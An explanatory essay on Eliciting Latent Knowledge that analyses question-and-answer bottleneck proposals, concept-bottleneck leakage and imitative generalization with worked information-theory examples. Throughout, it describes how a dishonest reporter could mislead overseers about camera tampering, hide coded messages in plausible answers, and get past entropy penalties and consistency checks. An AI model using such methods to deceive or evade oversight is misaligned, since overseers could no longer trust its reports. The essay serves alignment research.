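These penalties could make the model worse at prediction. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 situations, which is very few for a video. This matters because Christiano and colleagues require a solution to predict about as well as an ordinary model and run in a similar time. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar reply that the loss of accuracy may be small if a high-level summary, such as "the diamond is in the room", is enough to make good predictions.

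### The premises of the argument

The argument for honesty can be set out as five premises and a conclusion.

1. The questioner learns about each situation only from the reporter's answers.
2. Some of the training videos are impossible to predict well without more than human understanding.
3. A human simulator's answers contain only what a person would conclude, so they leave this extra understanding out.
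4. The direct translator's answers leave out nothing that human concepts can express.
5. Human concepts can express at least part of what the extra understanding reveals about those videos.

The direct translator allows better predictions than the human simulator. Both answer correctly in the easy cases that people have labelled, so the direct translator has the lower total loss.

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar state the fourth premise as an assumption and leave the fifth implicit. The fifth is easy to overlook because it seems to conflict with the second. But a prediction can be beyond human understanding even if human concepts can express it, because working something out is often much harder than stating it. Perhaps nobody can foresee that a sequence of 10,000 commands will open the vault door, but anyone can understand the statement that the door will be open. The bottleneck relies on cases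 like this. If the extra understanding concerned only the exact pattern of static on the screen, and no ordinary description could capture it, neither reporter could pass it on and the direct translator would have no advantage.

The third premise fits the input-only human simulator but not the full-video human simulator, because the predicted footage already reflects the model's superior understanding.

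If the premises hold, honesty has a strict advantage over the input-only simulator, so no inductive bias is needed to break a tie. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues. In their framework, the reward cannot depend directly on a variable that the developers do not observe, and the bottleneck meets this condition because nobody compares an answer about the diamond with the real diamond. But the diamond's location affects the recording, and the recording determines the prediction loss, so the reporter gets indirect feedback about something its trainers cannot see. The theorem concerns dishonest agents that receive the maximum reward throughout training, and the bottleneck is meant to prevent the human simulator from doing so. The theorem would still apply to any other dishonest reporter whose answers were as useful as the honest reporter's.

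### What the prediction loss measures

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar describe their training in words. One way to write it as a formula is

total loss = *L*<sub>prediction</sub>(*θ*, *φ*, *ψ*) + *λ* × *L*<sub>answers</sub>(*θ*, *φ*),

where *θ* stands for the adjustable numbers in the part of the model that works out what is going on, *φ* for those in the reporter and *ψ* for those in the questioner. The number *λ* sets how much the human answers count. In the baseline strategy, *φ* appeared only in the answer loss. Now it appears in the prediction loss too, so a change in the reporter can make the predictions better or worse.

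Let *V* be the rest of the video and *A* the answers the questioner receives. With a logarithmic loss, the prediction loss is the average of −log<sub>2</sub> *q*(*V* | *A*), where *q* is the probability that the questioner gave to the video that the camera actually recorded. Suppose that after a particular set of answers *a*, each possible video *v* really occurs with probability *p*(*v* | *a*). The average loss in these cases is

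−Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*(*v* | *a*) log<sub>2</sub> *q*(*v* | *a*) = H(*V* | *A* = *a*) + *D*.

The first term on the right is the *entropy* of the video given the answers, −Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*(*v* | *a*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*v* | *a*). It measures, in bits, the remaining uncertainty about the video. The second term, *D*, is the extra loss from the questioner's own errors. Because the logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, *D* is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

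The best possible questioner therefore has a prediction loss of H(*V* | *A*), which is this entropy averaged over all the sets of answers it might receive. Training cannot reduce the loss below this unless the reporter's answers change.

It is also possible to separate the reporter's contribution from uncertainty that nobody could remove. Let *X* be the starting footage and the actions. The reporter works only from *X*, so

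H(*V* | *A*) = H(*V* | *X*) + I(*V*; *X* | *A*).

H(*V* | *X*) is the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect understanding of *X*. The last term is the information about the video that *X* contains but the answers leave out. Only this term of the best possible loss differs between reporters, and the argument for the bottleneck is that the term is smaller for the direct translator.

These formulas assume a questioner that can use all the information in the answers. A real questioner has limited computing power, which may help the honest reporter. The Alignment Research Center considers such proposals most plausible when the second AI is computationally limited. A dishonest reporter's answers might contain all the necessary information but be too scrambled for the questioner to recover it. The actual loss would then be high even though H(*V* | *A*) was low.

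### Two plans that look alike

Imagine two plans that run the same maintenance commands in different orders. One order releases a latch that drops the diamond into a drawer, so the camera shows an empty pedestal. The other leaves the diamond in place. People who read the commands cannot tell which plan drops the diamond, and the two plans are equally common in the training data. For simplicity, suppose nothing else about the footage is uncertain.

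The input-only human simulator gives the same answers for both plans, because a person would. It might answer each time with 99% confidence that the diamond will stay on the pedestal. A questioner that used this probability would lose 3.3 bits on average. During training, the questioner would learn that the pedestal ends up empty half the time after these answers, so it would give each ending a probability of 50% and lose 1 bit. It cannot do better, since H(*V* | *A*) = 1. The direct translator's answers identify which plan leaves the pedestal empty, so the questioner predicts the right footage every time and loses 0 bits.

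If such cases make up 1% of the training data, the direct translator has an average advantage of 0.01 bits per example, or 1,000 bits over 100,000 videos. With *λ* at 1, this would not offset the 8,080 bits that patterned errors in 1% of 100,000 human answers add to the direct translator's loss, so training would still favour the human simulator. The direct translator would have the lower total loss if *λ* were below about 0.12, or if cases like the two plans made up more than about 8% of the videos. Trainers could also use more videos, since recordings do not need human labels. A million videos with the same share of difficult cases would give an advantage of 10,000 bits.

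Lowering *λ* has a drawback, because the prediction loss rewards answers for being informative, whether or not they are true. A reporter that always said "yes" when the pedestal would be empty and "no" when it would not would also allow perfect predictions. Only the human answers tie the words to their usual meanings, so they still need some weight. Friedl and colleagues mention another way to combine two objectives, which is to score a model on whichever it does worse on. This would prevent a model from making up for bad answers with good predictions, as it can when the two are summed.

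The empty pedestal is a favourable example because the honest answer concerns something the camera will show. Tampering is harder to see, but it sometimes leaves traces. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. Suppose half of a group of plans lead to such a screen, people cannot tell which ones, and the footage is the same for all the plans unless the screen rips. If *r* is the chance that a screen rips, and H(*p*) is the entropy of an event with probability *p*, the direct translator's advantage is H(*r*/2) − ½H(*r*).

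| Chance that a screen rips | Advantage per case, in bits | Average advantage if these are 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.311 | 0.0031 |
| 20% | 0.108 | 0.0011 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

The advantage shrinks quickly as tampering becomes harder to detect, and it disappears when the tampering is perfect. The reporter could then report the tampering honestly only by generalising from other cases. It might learn to translate the model's picture of the world because this helps when tampering leaves a trace, and keep doing so when tampering leaves none. This is plausible if the reporter uses a single method for every question, but the prediction loss does not require a single method.

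### Thinking through a human imitator

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a related design in *ELK Proposal* that makes the AI do part of its thinking in a simulation of a human mind. Turner assumes that both the AI and the person who labels the data reason with Bayes nets, and that the trainers have a perfect simulation of that person.

Suppose the AI has exactly 90 steps to predict a video, and the human imitator gets a third of them. The AI computes for 30 steps, and then a network called the encoder translates its conclusions into the imitator's Bayes net. The imitator reasons for 30 steps. Another network, the decoder, translates the result back, and the AI uses the last 30 steps to finish its prediction. The encoder then translates the AI's final state into the Bayes net, where a reporter looks up the answers to questions. The trainers keep the imitator fixed and train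 everything else to predict the video and answer the questions correctly.

The encoder could act as a full-video human simulator and put the resulting beliefs into the imitator's net. The answers would then match the human labels, but the imitator would have no inference left to do, so the AI would waste 30 of its 90 steps and predict less accurately. An encoder that passed on the AI's own beliefs would leave the imitator useful inference to do.

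This argument fails if the AI can predict the video perfectly in 60 steps. Turner would fix this by randomly varying the imitator's share of the work, so that it sometimes has to do nearly all of it. Randomising when the handover happens should also make it harder for the encoder to be honest when it needs help with a prediction and dishonest when it is about to be asked a question.

A dishonest encoder wastes time in Turner's design, rather than losing information as a dishonest reporter does in Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's. Turner therefore does not need training cases that are beyond human understanding, and he assumes that people basically understand all the labelled ones. The AI keeps its own state while the imitator works and can ignore whatever the imitator produces, so the design is not a true bottleneck. This makes it less burdensome, because developers could stop using the imitator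 for predictions after training and keep it only for answering questions.

Both designs rest on the premise that an honest translation into human concepts helps prediction more than human simulation does. Even if this is true, some other dishonest translation might help at least as much as the honest one. Turner credits Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, with an example in which the encoder works out what some imaginary extra cameras would show and passes their footage to the imitator. In training, this gives the imitator an accurate picture of the room and makes its reasoning about as useful as direct translation would. Later, a plan might fool the imaginary cameras too, and the reporter would say the diamond was safe while the AI knew it was gone.

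The Alignment Research Center gives a stranger example. If the AI needs the result of a calculation, it could describe to the imitator a fictional room where a computer is running that calculation, and make the computer's output matter to what happens next. The imitator would then work through the calculation. This could be an excellent use of its steps, but the imitator's beliefs would have almost nothing to do with the real vault.

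A reader of *ELK Proposal* asked why the AI would explain itself clearly instead of using the imitator in some unintended way. Turner agreed that his design would probably lead to the unintended use. He put the chance that every simple design has counterexamples at 90%.

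## Can a reporter support accurate predictions and still mislead people?

Yes, a reporter can do both if it answers questions about the room as if they were about the footage, as the full-video human simulator does. The questioner can infer the footage from those answers, so the prediction loss doesn't penalize such answers.

In the earlier example of two plans that look alike, the full-video human simulator correctly reports when the pedestal will be empty, because a person who saw it empty would say so. It therefore saves the same 1 bit as the direct translator. The two reporters differ only when the footage is misleading, and in those cases the simulator's false answer can help more in predicting the footage than the translator's true one.

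### One answer about the diamond

This example is new. Suppose the starting footage and the planned actions determine which of three things will happen, and the model understands them well enough to tell which. The bottleneck allows a single yes-or-no answer to the question "Is the diamond there?"

| What happens | How often | Camera shows | Honest answer | Full-video human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
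| The diamond is safe | 90% | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly steals it | 8% | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief steals it behind a tampered camera | 2% | Diamond | No | Yes |

The simulator's answer always matches the footage, so it leaves the questioner with 0 bits of uncertainty about what the camera shows. The honest reporter says "no" in 10% of cases. In those cases, the camera shows an empty pedestal 80% of the time and a diamond 20% of the time, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty, or 0.072 bits on average over all cases. Over 100,000 videos, the honest reporter leaves a total of about 7,200 bits.

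The original argument still works against the input-only human simulator. If people can't foresee any of the thefts, the simulator always answers "yes" and leaves 0.402 bits, much more than the honest reporter. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's proposal therefore rules out a reporter that ignores the model's understanding, but not one that uses that understanding to predict the footage and ignores it when describing the room.

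Letting the questioner ask more questions would remove the honest reporter's disadvantage without giving it an advantage. If the questioner could also ask "What will the camera show?", both reporters would answer correctly and leave 0 bits. But the questioner's reward depends only on the footage, so reinforcement learning would tend to teach it to ask about the footage directly. Its predictions would then be the same whatever the reporter said about the diamond.

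The Alignment Research Center raises the same objection to rewarding a reporter for helping a *person* predict future video. The human simulator's answers would help more than honest ones, because they describe a world that works the way the person expects. The Center acknowledges that this simulator must do extra computation to predict the video before it can answer. But penalising the extra computation might not help, because a model can sometimes tell that tampering will succeed before it knows what will happen behind the camera. For example, once a robber controls the camera, the model can predict what people will believe, even if the robber hasn't yet decided whether to take the diamond.

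### Predicting the model's internal state instead

Most entries in this prize category had the second AI guess the predictor's internal activity. This looks like an improvement on having it guess the footage, because any information the predictor has about tampering must be represented somewhere inside it, even when the tampering leaves no trace on the video.

Suppose for simplicity that the internal state records only which of the three outcomes will happen. The honest reporter's "yes" identifies the state, and its "no" leaves two possibilities, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.072 bits, as before. The simulator's "no" identifies the state, but its "yes" covers both a safe diamond and a hidden theft. Hidden thefts make up 2 of every 92 "yes" cases, so a "yes" leaves 0.151 bits of uncertainty, and the average over all cases is 0.139 bits. The honest reporter now leaves 0.067 fewer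 bits per case, or about 6,700 fewer over 100,000 cases.

This result depends on how common each outcome is. If the diamond is safe in 20% of cases, visibly stolen in 50% and secretly stolen in 30%, the simulator does better.

| What the questioner predicts | Safe / visible theft / hidden theft | Honest reporter leaves | Full-video human simulator leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage | 90% / 8% / 2% | 0.072 bits | 0 bits |
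| Internal state | 90% / 8% / 2% | 0.072 bits | 0.139 bits |
| Footage | 20% / 50% / 30% | 0.764 bits | 0 bits |
| Internal state | 20% / 50% / 30% | 0.764 bits | 0.485 bits |

The reason is easier to see in a formula. Let *S* be the internal state and *A* the answer. Each reporter's answer is determined by the state, so

H(*S* | *A*) = H(*S*) − H(*A*).

The first term on the right is the same for both reporters, so the questioner does best with the reporter whose answers vary more. For yes-or-no answers, that is the reporter closer to an even split. With the first set of frequencies, the honest reporter says "no" 10% of the time and the simulator 8%, so the honest reporter is slightly more informative. With the second set, the honest reporter says "no" 80% of the time and the simulator 50%, so the simulator is more informative. In this example, the honest reporter is more informative whenever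 safe diamonds are more common than visible thefts, however common tampering is.

Trainers could choose their training cases with this in mind, but a real network's state has far more than three values, and they would not know which facts took up most of it. Rewarding varied answers also would not ensure that the answers were true. The Center considered such a reward and found that a reporter could earn it by using the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the situations consistent with the footage, then describing that one. Having a second AI decode the answers makes this harder only if the second AI can't learn to undo the scrambling.

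A few entrants proposed a third kind of target, in which the second AI uses the answers to carry out a physical task, such as defending the sensors. An AI deciding which cameras to repair needs to know about tampering. In the example, the honest answer again leaves it with 0.072 bits of uncertainty, and the simulator's answer leaves it with 0.139. But to use this target, the trainers need to tell whether the AI defended the sensors successfully, which is difficult if the tampering is good enough to fool them.

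### Different answers can be equally informative

The questioner can also ask, "Was the camera tampered with?" In the three cases, the honest reporter answers the two questions with "there, not tampered", "gone, not tampered" and "gone, tampered". Another reporter gives the same answers in the first two cases but says "there, tampered" in the third, when a thief has secretly taken the diamond.

Both reporters give a different pair of answers in each situation, so both leave 0 bits of uncertainty about the footage and about the internal state, however often each situation occurs. One of them is wrong about the diamond every time it matters, but the questioner can learn either set of meanings equally well. The full-video human simulator would still say "there, not tampered" and leave 0.139 bits of uncertainty about the internal state. So the second question helps against that simulator but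 not against every dishonest reporter.

Answers from people could break the tie if they included some cases of obvious tampering where the diamond was gone. And a person who hears "there, tampered" at least knows to be suspicious. But suppose there is a third question whose answer nobody can check, such as whether a wire hidden behind the wall is frayed. The reporter could then answer "there, not tampered" whenever the diamond appears on camera, which would give people no warning, and use its answer about the wire to tell the questioner which of those cases are thefts.

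### Questions that let the questioner do the thinking

The questioner can get around the bottleneck by asking what the input was, as Krakovna, Varma and Kumar anticipated. A human simulator would answer correctly, because people can read a list of commands even if they can't foresee its effects. Systems that put a model's internal activity into words have a similar loophole. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that these systems can do well in training by repeating the original text verbatim.

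Limiting the length of the answers would prevent the reporter from passing on the whole input. A plan of 10,000 commands, each of one of 16 kinds, would take 40,000 yes-or-no answers to describe in full.

The questioner may not need the whole input, though. In the example of the two plans, what the footage showed depended on the order of the maintenance commands, so the questioner could ask, "Does the lock test come before the fan test?" A person could answer this by reading the plan, so even an input-only human simulator would answer it correctly. A questioner that understood what the order implied would then predict the footage perfectly. Limits on length and penalties for unnatural language would not prevent this, because the question is short and natural.

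The more effective fix is to make the questioner too weak to work out the plan's consequences, so that it has to rely on a reporter that has already done so. But the questioner also needs considerable computing power to produce detailed footage, so trainers would need to find one that can do this without being able to work out the plan's consequences.

### Hidden codes in ordinary answers

A reporter can also communicate through its choice of words. The Alignment Research Center calls this simple steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent one. "Yes", "Yes, it is" and "It's still there" mean the same to a person but could mean different things to the questioner. If each answer has eight equally acceptable phrasings, the choice among them can carry 3 bits of information, so 20 answers can carry 60 bits without people noticing.

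This is fairly easy to fix. The trainers can allow only a small set of answers, such as "yes" and "no", or have another program reduce every answer to its plain meaning before the questioner sees it. The penalty for unnatural language also helps prevent odd phrasings.

Codes that use the content of the answers are harder to remove. On many questions, people are unsure of the answer and the reporter knows it, so nobody will correct an arbitrary answer. Suppose there are ten faults that people can't check for, and each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others. Ten honest answers carry only about 0.81 bits in total, because they are nearly always "no". If the reporter uses the same ten answers as a code, they can carry 10 bits. The Center says such codes are computationally simple to define and considers them available in essentially every case. A proposal that such codes could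 defeat received only an honourable mention.

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's penalty on entropy is meant to discourage this kind of variation. If *μ* is the weight of the penalty and the questioner has to predict the internal state, the training objective becomes

H(*S* | *A*) + *μ* × H(*A*) = H(*S*) − (1 − *μ*) × H(*A*).

If *μ* is below 1, varied answers still reduce the total, whether they vary with the facts or because they carry a code. If *μ* is above 1, the best reporter always gives the same answer. The penalty removes variation that the questioner can't use, and a code raises the total if each bit of it saves less than *μ* bits of prediction loss. But the penalty applies equally to honest information. When the questioner predicts footage in the three-situation example, the penalty even widens the simulator's lead, because the simulator's answers vary slightly less than the honest ones.

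### Requiring the answers to be consistent

Consistency checks are more promising, because they use the meaning of the answers. If the reporter says that a screen covers the lens, its answers about who put the screen there and whether anyone opened the door must be consistent with that. If only 16 combinations of ten yes-or-no answers are consistent, a code can carry at most 4 bits instead of 10. The code also becomes harder to compute, because the reporter can no longer choose each answer separately.

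Christiano and colleagues suggest extending the checks across situations. A person might compare two cases with nearly identical actions and footage, where the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that case, this suggests that it is describing what people can detect. A reporter that handles each case separately would often fail such a test. To pass, it would have to check each answer against those it might give in a huge number of other cases, and at some point it might be easier to report the truth.

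Christiano and colleagues object that a dishonest reporter could learn to play the "look consistent game", giving whatever answers pass the checks. They suspect that some dishonest strategy can always win this game, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. It is less clear whether such a strategy needs little enough computation for training to find it. The strategy depends mostly on how people reason, so the computation it needs might stay about the same as the predictor becomes more complicated, while honest translation needs more. They say that this argument is far from conclusive.

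In the Alignment Research Center's harder counterexample, the reporter hides a coded message in a consistent story. It considers all the situations that a person would find plausible given the footage, and describes the one that encodes its message. Its answers fit together, and none looks strange on its own. The Center's simplest illustration is a question about the far side of the moon, where almost any answer is compatible with what happens in the vault. Trainers could leave out irrelevant questions like this, but relevant ones can also leave many answers open, especially when people think that tampering is possible. The footage may not show whether someone tampered with the camera.

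The earlier example of a plan that repeatedly reads the same location in memory shows how this could work. A person who watched the footage thought tampering and a successful defence were equally likely. A reporter that gave each story half the time would seem well calibrated, and its choice of story could carry a full bit of information about something unrelated, such as how a shadow will move across the wall. An honest reporter would nearly always say "tampered" in cases like this, so the questioner would learn almost nothing about the shadow from its answer.

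It may be too hard for a reporter to encode information this way efficiently. The Center considers it a substantial extra assumption that an efficient method exists, so it awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeats. A reader of the bottleneck proposal asked how its penalties would deal with steganography, and had the impression that there are no simple solutions. Krakovna replied that an entropy penalty should discourage arbitrary variation if coded answers have higher entropy than true ones, but agreed that the penalty does not address the general case.

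### Do trained networks misuse their concepts?

Nobody appears to have published a test of the full question-and-answer bottleneck, but researchers have studied a simpler, related design, the *concept bottleneck model*, a good deal. This model first scores an input on concepts that people have labelled, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then uses the scores to predict something else, such as the species. When developers train both parts together, the loss is the prediction loss plus *λ* times the loss on the concept labels. The question-and-answer bottleneck's loss has the same form, with answers in place of concept scores.

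These models often store extra information in their scores, which researchers call *leakage*. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that leakage lowers the training loss, because the extra information improves the final prediction, and the scores can still describe the concepts accurately. For example, a model might recommend cancer treatments using concepts from a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those concepts covers. The model can learn to record the spread in its score for the tumour's appearance. A doctor who corrected that score would change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the tumour's appearance.

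Parisini and colleagues also trained models on an artificial task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the correct prediction was "yes" if at least one concept was present. With *λ* at 1, the scores for the first concept already varied with the second concept and with the final label. With *λ* at 0.01, their distribution looked more like the final label's than the concept's own. This is a concern for the bottleneck proposal, because in the earlier calculation *λ* had to be below about 0.12 for better predictions to outweigh patterned errors in the human answers. These values aren't directly comparable because the settings differ so much, but in both, a low *λ* protects the concepts less.

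Ordinary training on a loss that rewards leakage was enough to produce it in these experiments. They are therefore good evidence that the simpler codes would arise in a question-and-answer bottleneck without strong countermeasures. They are weaker evidence for the harder counterexample, which requires constructing a believable false story. Leaking information through a continuous score is easier because its decimal places can carry the extra information.

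According to Parisini and colleagues, developers can prevent leakage in concept models by training the concept scores separately from the final prediction and rounding each score to 0 or 1 before using it. The separate training removes the incentive to store extra information, but in ELK it would also remove the incentive for honesty, because the reporter would learn only from human answers, as it does in the baseline strategy. Rounding alone limits leakage but doesn't prevent it. In the three-situation example, the full-video human simulator gives only yes-or-no answers, and its single answer still conveys the footage perfectly.

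### Repairs that depend on knowing the truth

Instead of separating the two parts, trainers could penalise the leakage itself. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual design isn't a real bottleneck at all. It requires each part of the summary to predict its concept, but this part could in the worst case encode the entire input and still meet the requirement. They add a penalty on

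I(*Z*; *X* | *C*),

where *Z* is the part of the summary assigned to a concept, *X* is the input and *C* is the concept's true value. This is the information that *Z* gives about the input beyond what the true value already gives. In their experiments, the penalty produced representations with less leakage than the existing alternatives.

It would also work in the three-situation example if the trainers knew where the diamond was. An honest answer contains nothing beyond the diamond's true status, so its penalty is 0. The simulator's answer is "no" when the theft is visible and "yes" when it is hidden, so it reveals which kind of theft took place. Its penalty is 0.072 bits, equal to the advantage it had when predicting the footage. Any weight above 1 on the penalty would make honesty the better strategy.

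But if the trainers have only the labels of people who watched the footage, *C* is what those people believed. The simulator's answers always match theirs, so its penalty is 0. The honest answer shows which of the apparently safe diamonds are missing. This counts as 0.139 bits of extra information, so the same penalty now favours the simulator.

Methods for measuring leakage have this limitation too. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the true concepts. In the example, someone who knew only whether the diamond was really there could predict the footage correctly 98% of the time, while the simulator's answers allow perfect predictions. This 2-percentage-point excess would expose the simulator, but only to someone with a record of the hidden thefts. Checking the answers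 would reveal less, since the simulator is right about the diamond in 98% of cases. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) similarly notes that trained models' concepts can be highly accurate and still carry information that doesn't belong to them.

These tools could still help researchers study the bottleneck in a laboratory. They could build a simulated vault where they know about every theft, train the model on answers from people who don't, and measure how much of the model's accuracy comes from leakage. That would show whether the penalties on length, entropy and unnatural language work well enough in practice, at least for models and deceptions of that kind.

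### What the bottleneck costs in performance

All of this assumes that honest answers in human terms are good enough to make competitive predictions. If *C* now stands for everything that people could say about a situation, then even a perfectly accurate and honest reporter leaves out I(*V*; *X* | *C*), the information about the video *V* that is in the input but that human concepts can't express. Developers give up this much accuracy for honesty, and a reporter could gain at most this much by using a code to pass on what human concepts leave out. The incentive to get around the bottleneck with a code is therefore strongest where the bottleneck loses the most accuracy.

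Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, shows how much accuracy a model can lose when it is designed to prevent leakage. He trained models to identify bird species from photographs using only 22 labelled concepts. A model designed to prevent leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 extra numbers in its bottleneck, free to hold any information, identified 73.3%. The two were almost equally good at recognising the labelled concepts.

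Ordinary language can express far more than 22 concepts, so a question-and-answer bottleneck should lose less information, though it may still lose a lot. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models which generate their own concepts in words also tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), descriptions of a language model's internal activity recovered 60% to 80% of its variance, even though the reconstruction objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true.

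Ontology mismatch could make the loss much worse. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without considering what any individual believes or wants. Someone could still translate its conclusions into statements about individuals, but those statements might be of little use for making the predictions. They worry most about cases where the model's concepts don't correspond to human ones, even as more detailed or more abstract versions of them. An honest reporter would then have to leave out much of what made the model accurate.

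For concept models, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts some leakage and controls where it goes. One part of the summary holds the labelled concepts, and another holds whatever else the prediction needs. During training, developers replace the concept scores with their true values, and the model predicts from those values and the rest of the summary. This encourages the model to use the concepts for what they mean and the other part for what they leave out. His model with 500 extra numbers used this method, and it relied on nearly the same concepts as the leak-free model to identify each species.

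An ELK version would let the questioner see some of the model's internal activity alongside the reporter's answers. That would restore most of the lost accuracy, and the reporter would no longer need a code to pass on what words can't express. But if the extra channel also revealed what the camera would show, the questioner could predict the footage without the reporter's answers, and the prediction loss would no longer reward honest ones. The trainers would have to keep everything an honest answer could supply out of the channel. Espinosa Zarlenga's method does this using the true value of every concept, but the trainers don't have those values for a hidden theft.

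## What labels would separate the truth from what people believe?

Penalties on leakage could not expose the hidden thefts because the trainers had no record of them. If they had one, they could also train the reporter directly on it, and each correct label for a theft that fools observers would favour the honest reporter.

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to produce labels that are right where an ordinary observer would be wrong. A reporter that imitates ordinary observers would not fit these labels, but one that imitates better-informed people still could.

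### Labels from the person who ran the vault

A trusted person could operate the SmartVault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage in their place. The operator doesn't have to be cleverer than the observers, because the operator chose the actions to have a particular effect and the observers have to guess what it was.

Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan that uses flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is working. If observers think of three flaws at random, they include the one the operator used 3% of the time. A reporter that imitates observers would contradict the operator's label in the other 97% of cases.

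The direct translator's answer matches the label whenever the predictor recognises the trick, and the predictor probably does recognise it if it correctly predicts that the footage will look normal. The operator may sometimes fool the predictor too, and then the direct translator's answer is also wrong.

However, a reporter could do just as well by imitating an observer who checks all hundred flaws. Such an observer would understand the operator's plan, because the plan uses only ideas that people already have. In practice, the reporter can't check every possibility. For example, an operator could encrypt a message that an observer would need an impractically long time to decrypt. But the predictor probably couldn't decrypt it either, so the direct translator would have no advantage.

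The two reporters give different answers once the SmartVault's plans use knowledge that no person has. Christiano and colleagues describe an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a physical property of transistors that people don't know about. The patient observer would check all hundred flaws, find nothing and report that the diamond was safe. Asking what the operator would say doesn't help, because a person who carried out this attack would probably have done so by accident, without knowing that it had corrupted the camera's memory.

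### Labels from people with AI assistants

AI assistants could help people understand more by proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and explaining the results. An operator who learned from them could devise tricks that no unaided person would recognise, however long they looked. A reporter that reasoned only from what people know now would then get some of the labels wrong.

The assistants might themselves be dishonest. Researchers have proposed training methods to prevent this, such as debate and iterated amplification, which break a hard task into smaller parts until people can judge the smallest ones directly. Christiano and colleagues see many possible problems with these methods, but assume for the sake of argument that they work and that the assistants honestly describe what they find.

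Even then, the assistants might not find everything the predictor has learned. Gradient descent keeps a change if it improves predictions, whether or not anyone could explain it, while research proceeds by steps people understand. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with one that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The version that explains could take far more resources to train.

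This matters because Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only slightly more resources than ordinary training. Suppose the developers spend their whole budget on research. A reporter that reasons from the best understanding people have reached by then will fit every label, but it will miss any tampering that depends on something people don't yet understand. Christiano and colleagues call this gap plausible but do not claim to have established it. The counterexample would be defeated by showing that human researchers can learn anything gradient descent can, with similar resources.

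### Adopting the best predictive model

*Imitative generalization* tries to close the gap by letting gradient descent improve the human picture of the world. It searches through possible changes to that picture for the one that would allow people to make the best predictions. Nobody has time to try out every change, so a model learns to predict how a person with AI assistants would reason after adopting it. The search also takes into account how plausible people would find each change. One way to write this is to choose the change *z* that maximises

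log<sub>2</sub> *P*<sub>H</sub>(*z*) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *P*<sub>H</sub>(*v*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*),

where *P*<sub>H</sub>(*z*) is the probability that people give the change beforehand, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the starting footage and actions in example *i*, and *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is the video that followed.

This search might find the missing facts about transistors on a budget too small for researchers to discover them themselves. An operator who adopted the improved picture could then use these facts to devise and correctly label new kinds of tampering.

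For this to work, the operator still needs to know what a diamond is. The best change might add transistors and keep familiar objects, but it might also replace everything with variables that people have never used. Suppose people find the replacement much less plausible, so its first term is 4,000 bits worse, but it predicts each video 0.1 bits better. The replacement then scores better overall after 40,000 videos because, as with patterned label errors, enough data outweighs a fixed advantage.

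An operator who adopted the replacement could predict the footage very well but would have no way to say whether the diamond was in the room. It would be worse if the replacement kept the word "diamond" but changed its meaning, because the operator might then produce false labels without noticing.

### Ontology mismatch

Imitative generalization fails when there is an ontology mismatch, meaning that people and the AI use different concepts to model the world. In Christiano and colleagues' textbook example, the difference is in physics. People might think in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI's model is built on atoms, or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find such cases useful to think about but unlikely in practice. They also consider them relatively easy, since researchers are good at working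 out how one level of physics gives rise to another.

The mismatch can also run the other way, as in the earlier example of an AI that predicts society without considering what individuals want. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches that fit neither pattern, and they give large language models as a possible example. By 2021, researchers had recognised some of the structures inside these models but could not identify many others, and Christiano and colleagues thought that more capable models might be harder to understand.

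With ontology mismatch, a question can have a clear answer that nobody can find in the model. This is different from vagueness, where the answer itself is unclear. For example, replacing a diamond's atoms one at a time over many years would be a borderline theft, and Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the term *ontology identification* for finding the correspondence between the model's concepts and human ones. It offers the intuition that the model's picture of the world and the human one both predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, so an honest translation should go from the model's picture to reality and from there to the human picture. It does not define this translation precisely or prove that it always exists.

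Labels for easy cases are not enough to identify the correct translation of what a model knows into answers. Suppose each possible translation takes 2,000 bits to describe, so there are 2<sup>2000</sup> candidates, and people check each one against 1,000 yes-or-no labels. If a wrong translation has an even chance of matching each label, about 2<sup>1000</sup> wrong translations will match them all.

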